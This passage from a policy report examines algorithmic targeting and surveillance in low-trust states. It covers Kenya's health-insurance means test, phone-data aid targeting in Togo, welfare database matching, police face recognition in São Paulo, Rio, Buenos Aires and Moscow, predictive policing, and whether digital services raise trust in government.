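The model predicted consumption correctly for 16% of the poorest households and overestimated it for 80%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. These errors result from the model's mathematics and can occur without any official favouring anyone.

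Lighthouse Reports also calculated the exclusion error rate, the share of poor households that the model classified as not poor. It was 39% for the poorest 40% of households, which roughly matches the official poverty line, and more than half for the poorest quarter. If a cash transfer with a fixed budget had exactly 400 places, and 400 of 1,000 households were poor, an error rate of 39% would leave 156 poor households with nothing and give their places to 156 better-off households. Each exclusion error would then have a matching inclusion error. In Kenya, the number of places isn't fixed, and a poor household that the model misses usually gets a higher bill instead.

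Poor households that resemble richer ones fared worst. Families with electricity are on average better off, so the model was more likely to misclassify a poor family that had it. It was also more likely to misclassify poor families that were mostly female, lived in a more affluent county or had a head who had finished secondary school. One couple in the survey, an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County, sometimes skipped meals. Under the model, they would pay more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had done a year of vocational training.

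The audit used Lighthouse Reports' reconstruction of the model, and the authority may have adjusted its own version in ways it did not disclose. The reconstruction does explain about as much of the variation as a model in a working paper by a researcher who worked on the early design. The survey test cannot capture any misreporting by real applicants, who fill in the form themselves. The 80% figure may also be somewhat too high because surveys measure consumption imperfectly. Some households look poorest only because they forgot purchases or were interviewed in a bad month, and a higher estimate may be closer to the truth for them. This could explain part of the error, but it is unlikely to explain the error for a family that skips meals.

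### What the designers knew

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government had to choose between classifying poor households correctly and classifying rich ones correctly, and it chose the rich. He reasoned that a rich person charged too little would never report it, whereas a poor person charged too much would appeal. That reasoning is sound if appeals are easy, but the policy makes the poor responsible for finding and correcting the state's mistakes, much as the fingerprint check in Jharkhand did.

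Shortly before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight assessed the model for the authority. In its report, which the reporters obtained, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had few respondents from the poorest areas and was out of date after several economic shocks. IDinsight considered the system "highly likely to miscalculate" contributions without new data.

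IDinsight then proposed changes to the model. A first model would sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and further models would place them in narrow bands. Fixed rules would override some results, for example by moving every household whose head was retired or not working into a low band. IDinsight estimated that the changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7% but did not guarantee an overall improvement. When Lighthouse Reports tested the changes on the 2021 survey, the share of households placed in the correct band fell from 54% to 47%. IDinsight had used a survey it collected itself, so both results may be right for their samples. The authority later told the reporters that it was still using the original model.

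The government also stood to gain from the errors. According to The Elephant, an engineer who helped build the model said officials asked whether it could produce a higher yield.

### The authority's defence

The authority answered in a press statement in May 2026, which Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, summarised. Under the old scheme, it said, some informal workers paid up to 5% of their income while high earners paid as little as 0.17%. It said that it consulted universities and development partners on the design, that the government pays for households it identifies as destitute, and that anyone can request a review. It also published the distribution of charges for informal households:

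| Monthly charge | Share of informal households |
|---|---|
| KSh 300–500 | 45% |
| KSh 501–850 | 47% |
| KSh 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% |
| Above KSh 3,500 | 0.4% |

The comparison with the old fee is fair, as the earlier table suggests. But informal workers could choose whether to join the old scheme, so those who could not afford KSh 500 could stay out. The new charge is compulsory, which makes an overestimate more serious.

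The distribution of charges does not refute the audit's findings, because it shows what people pay, not what they earn. A regression that pulls every household's estimated income toward the average would also give most households modest charges within a narrow range.

A community health worker in Nairobi told the reporters that KSh 650 was the most common charge among the people she registers. That charge does not by itself prove an error. It is 2.75% of a household income of about KSh 23,600. A family of four at the urban poverty line of KSh 7,193 per person has about KSh 28,800, and 2.75% of that is about KSh 790. The harm to such a family comes from charging poor people at all. But a household with KSh 6,500 would be paying 10% of its income, and in that case the model has badly overestimated the household's income.

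Having to pay a full year of premiums at once adds to the burden. Peris Nduta, who washes other people's clothes for a living, broke her leg and had to find KSh 7,800 for the year's premiums before an operation. The authority now promotes a plan for paying in instalments, but the plan does not change the estimate.

Nyambura (2026) reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* that the authority had promised to refine the tool as it gathered more household data. Deputy President Kithure Kindiki had already promised a review in early 2025, after members of parliament complained, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry*. In late November 2026 the means test was still in use, and the authority had announced no new model.

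Registration has reached 33.7 million people, but many of them do not pay. According to allAfrica, the authority had 16.81 million principal members at the end of March 2026, of whom 12.6 million worked informally, but only 4.78 million active contributors. If employers were paying for all 4.2 million salaried members, fewer than 600,000 informal members, or about 5%, were contributing. Informal workers in many countries let health insurance lapse, so this rate does not measure how many had been overcharged, but the model is failing to bring in money from most of the people it was built to charge.

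### What the alternatives score

Critics of proxy means tests have to show that another method would do better. The audit did not compare the model with other methods, but researchers elsewhere have made such comparisons.

One alternative is to let communities decide who is poor. *Targeting the Poor* (2012), by Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, reports an experiment in 640 villages in Indonesia, a comparison case where surveys find fairly high trust in government. The researchers randomly assigned each village to use a proxy means test, rank its own households at a meeting, or combine the two. With poverty defined as living on less than $2 a day, the test's error rate was about 3 percentage points lower than the other methods'. But villagers were more satisfied with the community's choices, and the researchers found no sign that local elites had captured the process. Villagers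 apparently considered circumstances such as widowhood as well as spending when judging who was poor.

In 2020/21 Kenya's government paid insurance premiums for poor households and left much of the selection to counties, which relied on health volunteers and village elders. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?* reports that politicians used the lists to reward supporters and that errors in them caused mistrust within communities. The scheme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% completed the required biometric registration. The fuller study, *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026), rests on interviews with 23 officials and other insiders, so it is better evidence of how the interference worked than of how often it happened. The same insiders worried that proxy means testing, which replaced the old method, would exclude poor people and invite manipulation.

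A universal payment doesn't exclude poor people by misjudging their poverty, but less of the budget reaches them. If a government divides $100 equally among 100 people, 20 of whom are poor, the poor receive $20 in total. If it instead uses a test to pick 20 recipients and half of them turn out not to be poor, ten poor people get $5 each, $50 in total, and the other ten get nothing. In *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (2018), Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken used data from Indonesia and Peru and concluded that targeted payments can improve welfare substantially more than universal ones on the same budget, despite their errors.

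In *A Poor Means Test?* (2018), Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle simulated antipoverty programmes with data from nine African countries. Standard proxy means tests excluded many people who were not poor, but also many who were. Paying everyone, or using a simple scorecard based on who lives in the household, reduced poverty as much or almost as much. Even with a budget large enough to end poverty if the state had perfect information, no method cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter.

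The two studies differ in the countries they cover and in what they count. Targeting looks better where few people are poor and the survey data are good. Where half the population is poor, excluding the rest saves little money. Neither simulation included corruption, which matters because under a universal payment nobody has to bribe an official to be classified as poor.

Kenya may soon test the universal approach in university funding as well. Since 2023 it has used a means test to sort students into bands that determine their scholarships and loans. Students complained that the test had put poor applicants among the well-off, and one educationist said that many applicants cheated on the forms. The Star's *Why the current needs-based university funding model fell short* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President William Ruto proposed equal access to government funding for all students in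 public placements, although the old model stays in force until Parliament approves the change. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that Senator Boni Khalwale asked him to reconsider the health scheme too. The education researcher Emmanuel Manyasa doubted that the state could afford universal funding when it already owed public universities about KSh 21 billion.

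### Phone records in Togo

The strongest case for estimating poverty by algorithm comes from Togo, an authoritarian state. In 2020 its government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people during the pandemic but had no register of who they were. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues describe how they used satellite images and other data to find the poorest districts, then estimated the poverty of each applicant there from mobile phone use. They trained their model on subscribers who had also answered survey questions. The programme, Novissi, paid people through their phones, so no official handled the money.

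The phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic methods the government was considering, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. These percentages are relative, so if a geographic method missed 60 of every 100 poor people, the phone model would miss 47 to 58. The model increased exclusion errors by 9% to 35% compared with methods that need a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

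The phone model did better than the alternatives Togo had that year, but worse than what a better-prepared state could have done. It also suited its task, because Novissi only gave people money, and waiting a year for a household survey would have defeated the program's purpose.

The benchmark was weaker for the rural programme because interviewers could not measure consumption fully over the phone. The researchers instead used a proxy means test to decide who was really poor, so any mistakes the test shared with the model would not show up. The model also could not help anyone without a phone. Since few Togolese feel free to speak their minds, some may not want the state to use their phone records, even to give them money.

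*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), a later study in Bangladesh, compared phone data with a proxy means test and with nominations by neighbours. The proxy means test was the most accurate. Phone data were cheaper, so they made more sense for very large programmes that pay each household little.

### When the state merges its databases

Many governments now check applicants against records they already hold instead of sending someone to inspect the applicants' homes. This makes lying harder, but it also introduces errors unrelated to the model's R-squared.

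Jordan, a monarchy with limited political freedom, combines the two approaches in Takaful, a cash transfer programme that the World Bank supports. Human Rights Watch examined it in *Automated Neglect* (2023). The agency first removed applicants who failed fixed conditions, such as families with a car less than five years old. It then ranked the rest by 57 indicators, including their water and electricity use. Human Rights Watch argued that utility use is an unreliable guide to poverty, because poor families often have old appliances that waste power. When the budget is limited, a family can also lose its place because others now score as poorer, even if its own circumstances have not changed.

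The Indian state of Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika, which links records across government databases to profile each household. *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi, 2024) reports that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. One widow lost her ration because the system had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. After a court ordered new checks, officials found that at least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong. If that share held for all the cancelled cards, about 140,000 households lost their rations by mistake. India is again only a comparison case, but the same error could occur wherever many people share similar names and records are patchy.

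Serbia's Social Card, a register launched in 2022, gathers about 130 kinds of data on people who receive or apply for social assistance. It alerts social workers when the records suggest someone no longer qualifies. In *Trapped by Automation* (2023), Amnesty International described a Roma woman who lost her assistance after the system treated a donation for her daughter's funeral as income. The number of recipients fell by tens of thousands after the launch. Rising wages and emigration could explain some of the decline, and the total does not distinguish people who no longer qualified from people the register misjudged.

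A social worker could have recognised that the money was a funeral donation. In principle, Serbia still leaves the decision to social workers, but one with a heavy caseload has little reason to overrule an official register and risk being blamed for a mistake.

### Whether better models would help

Kenya's method is decades old, and far more capable software exists. *Predicting Poverty* (2025), a comparison of statistical and machine-learning models, finds that no model is best in all circumstances, but that machine learning tends to do better with more than about 15 variables. Kenya has 43. Brown and colleagues got better results by fitting the regression to poor households rather than to the average one. Kenya could therefore probably have chosen a better model.

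No model can distinguish between two households that give the same answers. To bring the rural overcharge in the worked example down from 1.9 to 1.2 times the correct amount, R-squared would have to rise from 0.46 to about 0.85. The urban model, which uses the same questions on a more varied set of households, reaches only 0.66. The missing information is about things like illness, debts and last month's wages, which cannot be learned by asking about floor material.

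More capable AI could help by using new information, such as mobile money statements or an interview with a street trader about good and bad months, to make a reasonable estimate. It could also handle appeals in several languages. All of this would require people to show the state more of their lives, and those with the most reason to fear the state may prefer to be misjudged. A less ambitious option would be a new survey of the poorest areas. Before Kenya's system started, IDinsight identified the lack of such a survey as the main problem, and no software could have made up for it.

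### How the ranking looks to the neighbours

People can see their neighbours' houses and hear about their premiums, but they can't easily find out why the premiums differ. One family might pay KSh 300 while the family next door, no richer, pays KSh 650 because it has electricity and a son who finished school. Kenya published its formula in the official gazette in 2024, but in mathematical notation. Brian Lishenga, who leads an association of private hospitals, compared the notation to ancient Egyptian and called the tool "a great tool for helping the government run away from responsibility".

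In Indonesia, badly targeted payments seem to have harmed relations between neighbours. Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah studied a large 2005 cash programme in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?* (2014). Where more of the money went to households that did not qualify, crime rose and people took part less in community groups. The study concerned trust among neighbours rather than in the state, but people who see the wrong families paid may well blame whoever drew up the list.

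Poor households may still prefer a formula to a list drawn up locally. In *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (2021), Patrick Premand and Pascale Schnitzer compared formulas with selection by community committees in Niger. People who had not been selected considered the formulas more legitimate, and the researchers found signs that some households had manipulated the committees. In Indonesia, by contrast, villagers had preferred to choose the recipients themselves. The most likely reason for the difference is how much people trust those who would do the choosing. A family that expects the village chief to put his relatives on the list may accept a formula it does not understand, though perhaps only until it learns its own result.

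## Policing: identification, prediction and the fear of political use

A family misjudged by a means test has usually applied for something, and it receives a bill or a refusal that it can dispute. Police face recognition, by contrast, scans people simply because they walk past a camera, and someone it misidentifies may first find out when an officer stops them.

The equipment is also easier to turn against critics. A government that wants to punish journalists can do little with records of their roofs and livestock. If it has cameras that recognise faces, it only has to add the journalists' photographs to the police watchlist. Distrustful citizens therefore have reason to worry about who controls the watchlist as well as about mistakes.

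### From a face to a stop

The police begin with a watchlist of photographs of the people they are looking for. Software converts each photograph into numbers that describe the face. When someone passes a camera, the software does the same with her face and compares it with every entry on the list. Each comparison produces a match score, which measures how alike the two faces are, so a score of 90% does not mean a 90% chance that they belong to the same person. If the best score is above a threshold set by the police, the software sends an alert. An operator then compares the pictures, checks that the warrant is valid and sends a patrol to stop the person.

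Even an accurate system will produce mostly false alerts if very few of the people it scans are wanted. In this invented example, the system detects 90% of wanted people and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else:

| People passing the cameras (invented figures) | Number | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 20 | 18 |
| Not wanted | 99,980 | about 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 118 |

Only 18 of the 118 alerts, or 15%, are correct, an example of what statisticians call the base-rate problem. The software wrongly flags just one innocent passer-by in a thousand, but innocent passers-by outnumber wanted ones by about 5,000 to one.

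The alerts are still useful. An officer who stopped people at random would find a wanted person once in 5,000 stops, while an officer who followed every alert would find one in about seven. If the operator then rejects 95 of the 100 false alerts and none of the true ones, officers will make 23 stops, 5 of which will be mistakes.

False alerts also increase with the length of the watchlist, because the software compares each passer-by with every entry. With 100,000 entries, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per person means that only one comparison in 100 million produces a false match. If the police double the list, they will get roughly 200 false alerts per 100,000 passers-by instead of 100. They can raise the match threshold to prevent this, but the system will then miss more wanted people.

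### What São Paulo and Rio report

São Paulo introduced its system, Smart Sampa, in 2024. Brazil may not count as a low-trust state, but the city publishes unusually detailed figures. The city government described the first six months of results in Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência* and the next six in Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*:

| | 21 Nov 2024 – 21 May 2025 | 22 May – 22 Nov 2025 |
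|---|---|---|
| People stopped after an alert | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested on a valid warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Freed on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Taken to a police station and released | 82 | 129 |
| – because the warrant had lapsed | 53 | 88 |
| – because of other errors in the records | 6 | 5 |
| – because of a face-recognition error | 23 | 36 |

About 91% of the stops ended in an arrest on a valid warrant. This is far higher than the 15% in the invented example, but the two figures measure different stages. The city counts only people whom officers stopped after an operator had checked the alert. Its second report doesn't include how many faces the cameras scanned, how many alerts the software raised or how many wanted people it missed. In that period the city made about seven stops a day with a network of 40,000 cameras. If the software compared even a million faces a day and gave a false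 alarm for 0.1% of them, it would raise 1,000 false alerts daily. So either its real false-alarm rate is much lower, or the operators reject nearly all the alerts.

The number of people officers took to a station because of a face-recognition error rose from 23 to 36, although the city had raised its threshold from 90% to 92%. The city attributes the cases partly to the watchlist, which grew from about 80,000 faces to 172,000, and says extra cameras also led to more alerts. A longer watchlist would lead to more such errors even if the software and the operators worked exactly as before.

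Most of the wrongful detentions resulted from outdated warrant records, not facial recognition errors. In 141 cases the software had identified the right person, but the courts had not removed a lapsed warrant from the national database. Half of these warrants were for unpaid child support.

Both reports say that face-recognition errors led to no arrests. The city can say this because it doesn't count taking someone to a police station as an arrest. AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026) reports that an 80-year-old man spent hours in custody because the system had confused him with a rapist. It also reports that armed police entered a mental health centre during a therapy session and handcuffed a patient whose warrant had lapsed. The city's security secretary, Orlando Morando, told AFP that nobody had stayed in prison by mistake, and the government blames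 the outdated warrants on the judiciary.

Many studies have found that face recognition makes more mistakes with Black faces, but São Paulo's data are too incomplete to determine whether this happens there. The city takes skin colour from the warrants, which often omit it. In the second period, skin colour was missing for 27 of the 36 people the software wrongly identified.

Rio de Janeiro's military police had worse results in the city centre in 2024 than São Paulo's, although its officers also filtered alerts. *Reconhecimento Facial* (Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,312 alerts. Officers never found the person in 753 cases, and 58 alerts failed for technical reasons. They stopped the other 501 people and arrested 248 of them. Of the rest, 106 were the wrong person, officers could find no warrant for 139, and 8 went free because of an election-period rule. About half of Rio's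 stops ended without an arrest, compared with 9% in São Paulo.

Ferreira and her co-authors, who are military police officers, stress the comparison with ordinary policing. They calculate that face recognition was 309 times as effective as traditional stops at finding fugitives. A large advantage is plausible, as the invented example shows. A Rio resident who dislikes random stops could reasonably prefer cameras if the police made fewer random stops as a result, but the study does not show that they did.

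### Buenos Aires and the people who were not wanted

When Buenos Aires launched its face-recognition system in 2019, the deputy head of the city government said that it would look only for people wanted by the courts (El Cronista, *El polémico plan del Gobierno que usa cámaras para reconocer delincuentes*). The national identity registry supplied personal data on conditions set out in a case file from the prosecution service (Ministerio Público Fiscal, 2023). The city had to destroy the data when it no longer needed them, with a registry representative present.

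Two civil society groups, the Argentine Observatory of Computer Law (ODIA) and the human rights organisation CELS, challenged the system in court. According to Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023), they pointed out that 141 of 1,648 people the police had detained were not wanted. That is 8.6%, close to the share of São Paulo's stops that ended in release at a station.

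In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reports that he found the city had gained access to biometric data on millions of people who were not wanted by the authorities, including politicians, judges, trade unionists and journalists. The national list of fugitives held only tens of thousands of names, so the city had no obvious need for the other data if it meant only to catch fugitives.

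Emmanuel Ferrario, by then the city's deputy head of government, dismissed the ruling as a partisan operation. He said the system had caught more than 2,000 murderers and rapists, according to El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*. That is more than the total detentions the claimants counted, although the two figures may cover different periods. In July the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city's appeal against his order, La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported. His findings about the searches are therefore serious evidence but not a settled judgment.

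In September 2022 another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had introduced the facial recognition system unconstitutionally, without properly protecting residents' rights. An appeal court agreed in April 2023 and barred the city from restarting the system until it met a series of requirements (CELS, *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality*, 2023). The system was still suspended at the end of 2025, when Argentine provinces were adopting similar ones (Brodersen, *Reconocimiento facial*, Clarín, 2025).

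The courts objected mainly to the lack of oversight, which better software would not fix. A perfectly accurate system could have been used just as easily to search for a judge or a journalist, and it would have found them more reliably.

### Finding a protester

Moscow shows how an authoritarian state can use the same technology against a critic it has decided to pursue. The city had about 175,000 cameras with live face recognition by September 2020 and more than 220,000 in 2022, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

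On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. The police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel that did not name him, but within about two days they had his name and home address. On 30 August they arrested him at an underground station and, by his account, told him that the cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not giving advance notice of a solo demonstration using an object that the law required him to declare.

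Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that they had, because he had no other explanation for how they had identified him so fast and the government did not deny it. In July 2023 the judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. They noted that Russian law did not limit whom the police could look for or how minor the offence could be. They did not decide whether police may ever use face recognition, but said that live use requires the highest level of justification.

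The Court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. By then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights and passed a law against carrying out such judgments. The ruling can guide courts in the Convention's remaining member states, but it did not restrain the police who had arrested him.

People may also change their behaviour merely because they expect to be identified. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) reports that Argentina's national government has encouraged officers to identify and register protesters, and has bought a licence for Clearview AI, a face-recognition service. Amnesty interviewed 21 people, including journalists, activists and pensioners, and some had gone to fewer protests or censored themselves online. The group is too small to show how common this is, and police violence at protests may have frightened people as much as the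 cameras did.

Fear of surveillance may also reduce support for digital government in general. David Karpa and Michael Rochlitz argue this in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (2024), which links experience of surveillance in authoritarian states to lower support. People who have attracted the state's attention may already have distrusted it, so the link does not prove that surveillance lowered their support.

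*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), by Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao, reports an experiment on opinions of the country's schemes for rating and blacklisting people and firms. University students randomly assigned to learn that the state could use the schemes for repression supported them less. Telling students that the schemes help to maintain social order did not increase support. Approval of a surveillance system in an authoritarian state may therefore depend on people not knowing how the state uses it.

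### Predicting where crime will happen

Place-based prediction estimates where crimes are likely to occur, without identifying anyone. The American program PredPol, for example, divided a city into squares about 150 metres wide and used the type, place and time of recorded crimes to choose which squares got extra patrols each day. It relied on the finding that a burglary makes further burglaries nearby more likely for a while.

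Predictive policing software uses only data on crimes that the police record. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies a month. In the first, people trust the police and report 60. In the second, people expect officers to ignore them or ask for money, and they report 20. The software will recommend three times as many patrols for the first district, so residents who distrust the police will get less protection.

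*The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2021) simulates predictive policing using survey data on crime victims in Bogotá, Colombia, and how often they went to the police. In the simulation, differences in reporting led the model to send too many patrols to some districts and too few to others.

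Offences that officers discover themselves cause the opposite problem. If two districts have equal amounts of drug dealing but the police spend 70% of their time in the first, they will record about 70% of the offences there. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to these records will keep sending 70% of patrols to the first district, and the new records will seem to confirm that choice. If the software sends every patrol to the district with the most records, the police will stop finding offences in the other. Senegal's tax audit records have a similar gap.

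*To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, simulated the use of PredPol's published method on drug arrests in Oakland, in the United States, a low-trust state. Health survey data suggested that drug use was spread widely across the city, but the method would have sent officers mostly to districts where they already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, compared patrols directed by an algorithm with patrols directed by analysts in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. But the analysts also used police records, so the algorithm could match them and still reproduce an existing bias.

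Uruguay, a comparison case with fairly high trust for Latin America, tested the crime-prediction software PredPol. Juan Ortiz Freuler and Carlos Iglesias report in *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2018) that the interior ministry found no significant advantage over reports by its own crime analysts. The ministry later dropped PredPol and kept the analysts' reports, which showed only where crimes had already occurred.

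Extra patrols in such places may have reduced robberies in Montevideo. *The Impact of a Hot Spot Policing Program in Montevideo, Uruguay* (2021), by Spencer Chainey and colleagues, evaluated a programme that began in 2016 and estimated that robberies fell by roughly a fifth compared with areas that did not receive the patrols. The police had not chosen the areas at random, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

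*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), by Christopher Blattman, Donald Green and colleagues, describes a randomised trial on 1,919 high-crime street segments in Bogotá, some of which received about twice the usual patrol time for eight months. The direct effects on crime were modest, and some property crime seemed to move to nearby streets. If patrols mostly displace crime, a police force may gain little from software that ranks places slightly better than an analyst's map.

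### Why people support the cameras

Critics of surveillance can underestimate how much people fear crime. São Paulo has about 6% of Brazil's population but had nearly one in five of the country's mobile phone robberies in 2024, according to AFP. A 68-year-old woman told the agency that Smart Sampa reminded her of George Orwell's *1984*, but that she completely approved of the system.

São Paulo's city government claims in *Jornal francês Le Monde projeta tecnologia do Smart Sampa em cenário internacional* (2026) that 91% of residents approve of the system, but does not explain how approval was measured. High support is plausible because a resident is far more likely to have had a phone stolen than to be one of the 59 people whom officers detained in a year because of a face-recognition error, and few residents will ever hear from those people. By October 2026 the city had 50,000 cameras and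 had returned 3,629 fugitives to prison, according to its *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* (2026).

It is less clear whether the cameras reduce crime. The city says robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025, but without a comparison with similar cities, other causes cannot be ruled out. Many of the people the system catches are not violent criminals. The city classes about half of the arrests as "other", a category that includes unpaid child support and traffic offences. Lawyers who criticise the programme told AFP that nearly all the people in this category owed child support.

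Support could also fall if residents feared for their own data. In November 2026, *Vazamentos do Smart Sampa expõem riscos da vigilância em SP* (Bolina, 2026) reported that two leaks had exposed data from the programme.

Distrust of the government does not always extend to the police. In the OECD's 2023 survey, 63% of people across the participating countries had high or moderately high trust in the police, compared with 39% for the national government. People who distrust politicians may still welcome police cameras. That is less likely in Peru, where most people distrust the police, but fear of crime may still lead people there to support the cameras despite the risk of misuse.

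### Whether police can earn trust

Graeme Blair, Jeremy Weinstein, Fotini Christia and colleagues tested whether police could gain trust by getting to know the public better. *Community Policing Does Not Build Citizen Trust in Police or Reduce Crime in the Global South* (2021) reports their coordinated randomised trials with police in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. In randomly chosen areas, officers held meetings with residents, patrolled on foot more often or gave people new ways to report problems. Each force adapted the programme to local conditions.

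The programmes did not raise trust in the police or reduce crime. Police leaders often gave them low priority, officers who had met residents moved to other posts, and forces lacked the resources to deal with problems residents raised. The trials tested community policing as these forces carried it out, so a better-funded version might do more. But if a resident reports a drug house at a meeting and nobody acts, that may only confirm her low opinion of the police. The value of alerts and predictions also depends on whether police act on them.

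Governments can also use technology to monitor police officers. In the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina, researchers randomly assigned body-worn cameras to officers in 2018. Daniel Barbosa, Thiemo Fetzer and colleagues report in *De-escalation Technology* (2021) that police used force about 61% less often when an officer on the call wore a camera. Officers with cameras also wrote more complete reports. These results are evidence that the cameras made police more trustworthy, but the experiment did not measure whether residents trusted them more.

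Body cameras record the conduct that makes citizens distrust the police, such as beatings and false reports, and give citizens evidence in a dispute. They can fail if officers switch them off or supervisors withhold the footage. In Santa Catarina, the military police, whose own officers wore the cameras, ended the programme in 2024.

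## Whether better digital services rebuild trust

The body-camera trial in Santa Catarina left open whether better conduct brings trust. Governments that put services online often hope that it does. That hope depends on a chain of five links:

1. The service works better than before.
2. The citizen notices.
3. She credits the state with the improvement.
4. She thinks better of the whole government, not only of the office she dealt with.
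5. She trusts the government more.

Some people are lost at each step between a better digital service and greater trust in government. In a hypothetical country of 100 adults, 60 use a digital service in a year. Of those, 40 notice that it has improved, 25 of those credit the state, and 8 of those think better of the government. If five of the eight distrusted the government before, the share of adults who trust it could rise by at most 5 percentage points, even though two-thirds of users noticed the improvement.

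### Whether users notice and credit the state

Most people who use public offices in wealthy countries are satisfied with them. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that 65% of recent users in the member countries were satisfied with administrative services, such as passports and benefit claims, compared with 46% in the five candidate countries. (The detailed results give 68% and 48%.)

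Speed and ease of access matter most for satisfaction with a service, and automation can improve both. In the OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026), users who were satisfied with the speed of a service were 11 percentage points more likely to be satisfied overall. The difference was 10 points for ease of access and 8 for ease of using a digital service. But the OECD warns that a faster service may raise expectations. People who once waited a month for a certificate may be delighted to get it in a day, but a year later they may complain if it takes two days.

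Many people never learn that a service exists or has changed. *E-government and citizen-state relations* (Ziaja, Geray and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the revenue service of Botswana, a comparison case with fairly good government by regional standards. Texting randomly chosen taxpayers about online services had a significant effect on how responsive they thought the government was, though perceived responsiveness is narrower than trust. The services had not changed, so people's opinions depended partly on whether they had heard of them.

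People who receive a benefit may not connect it with the state. In *The Submerged State* (2011), the American political scientist Suzanne Mettler reported a survey that asked people whether they had ever used a government social programme. About 60% of those who claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had not. People claim this deduction on a tax return, without visiting an office or dealing with an official. A fully automatic benefit may be just as easy to overlook, so it may earn the state less credit than a less convenient one.

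People may also credit a better service to someone other than the government. In *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, Chen, Kombo and colleagues (2026) told randomly chosen groups of people that a new online portal came from a firm, from the government or from a partnership between them, to test whether trust in the firm would transfer to its partner. Learning of the partnership did not raise trust in the government. People were more willing to use the portal when they believed the firm delivered it.

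MIT GOV/LAB's *Building trust in government in a digital world*, an earlier account of the project, suggests that people may see the use of a private provider as a sign that the government cannot do the job itself, which could reduce trust further. They may also have been loyal to the provider, Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator. Governments that lack engineers often hire a trusted company, but on this evidence they should not expect people's trust in the company to extend to the government.

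### From the office to the government

The table uses the OECD's survey to compare how two opinions relate to trust: satisfaction with administrative services, and the belief that the government bases its decisions on the best available evidence. It shows how much more likely people were to trust each institution if their opinion was one standard deviation more favourable, with other opinions and personal characteristics held constant. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the national average.

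| Opinion, and where | Civil service | Local government | National government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with administrative services, member countries | 5.6 points | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Satisfied with administrative services, candidate countries | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Government decides on evidence, member countries | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Government decides on evidence, candidate countries | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

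These figures come from the OECD's regression tables. Its chapter on AI gives slightly different associations between service satisfaction and trust in member countries, 5.4 points for the civil service and 4.1 for local government. In both sets, service quality matters most for trust in the institutions that provide services. Trust in the national government is much more closely related to how people judge large policy decisions than to service quality. This also holds in the candidate countries, where trust is mostly low.

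The figures also suggest that a realistic improvement might achieve little. Suppose the standard deviation of satisfaction is 2.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale and a reform makes everyone one point more satisfied, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations. If the whole association between satisfaction and trust were causal, trust in the civil service would rise by about 2.2 percentage points in member countries. Trust in the national government would rise by about 0.8 points there and 1.1 in the candidate countries. By comparison, trust in Iceland's government rose by 23 points between 2023 and 2025, after an election had brought in a new coalition.

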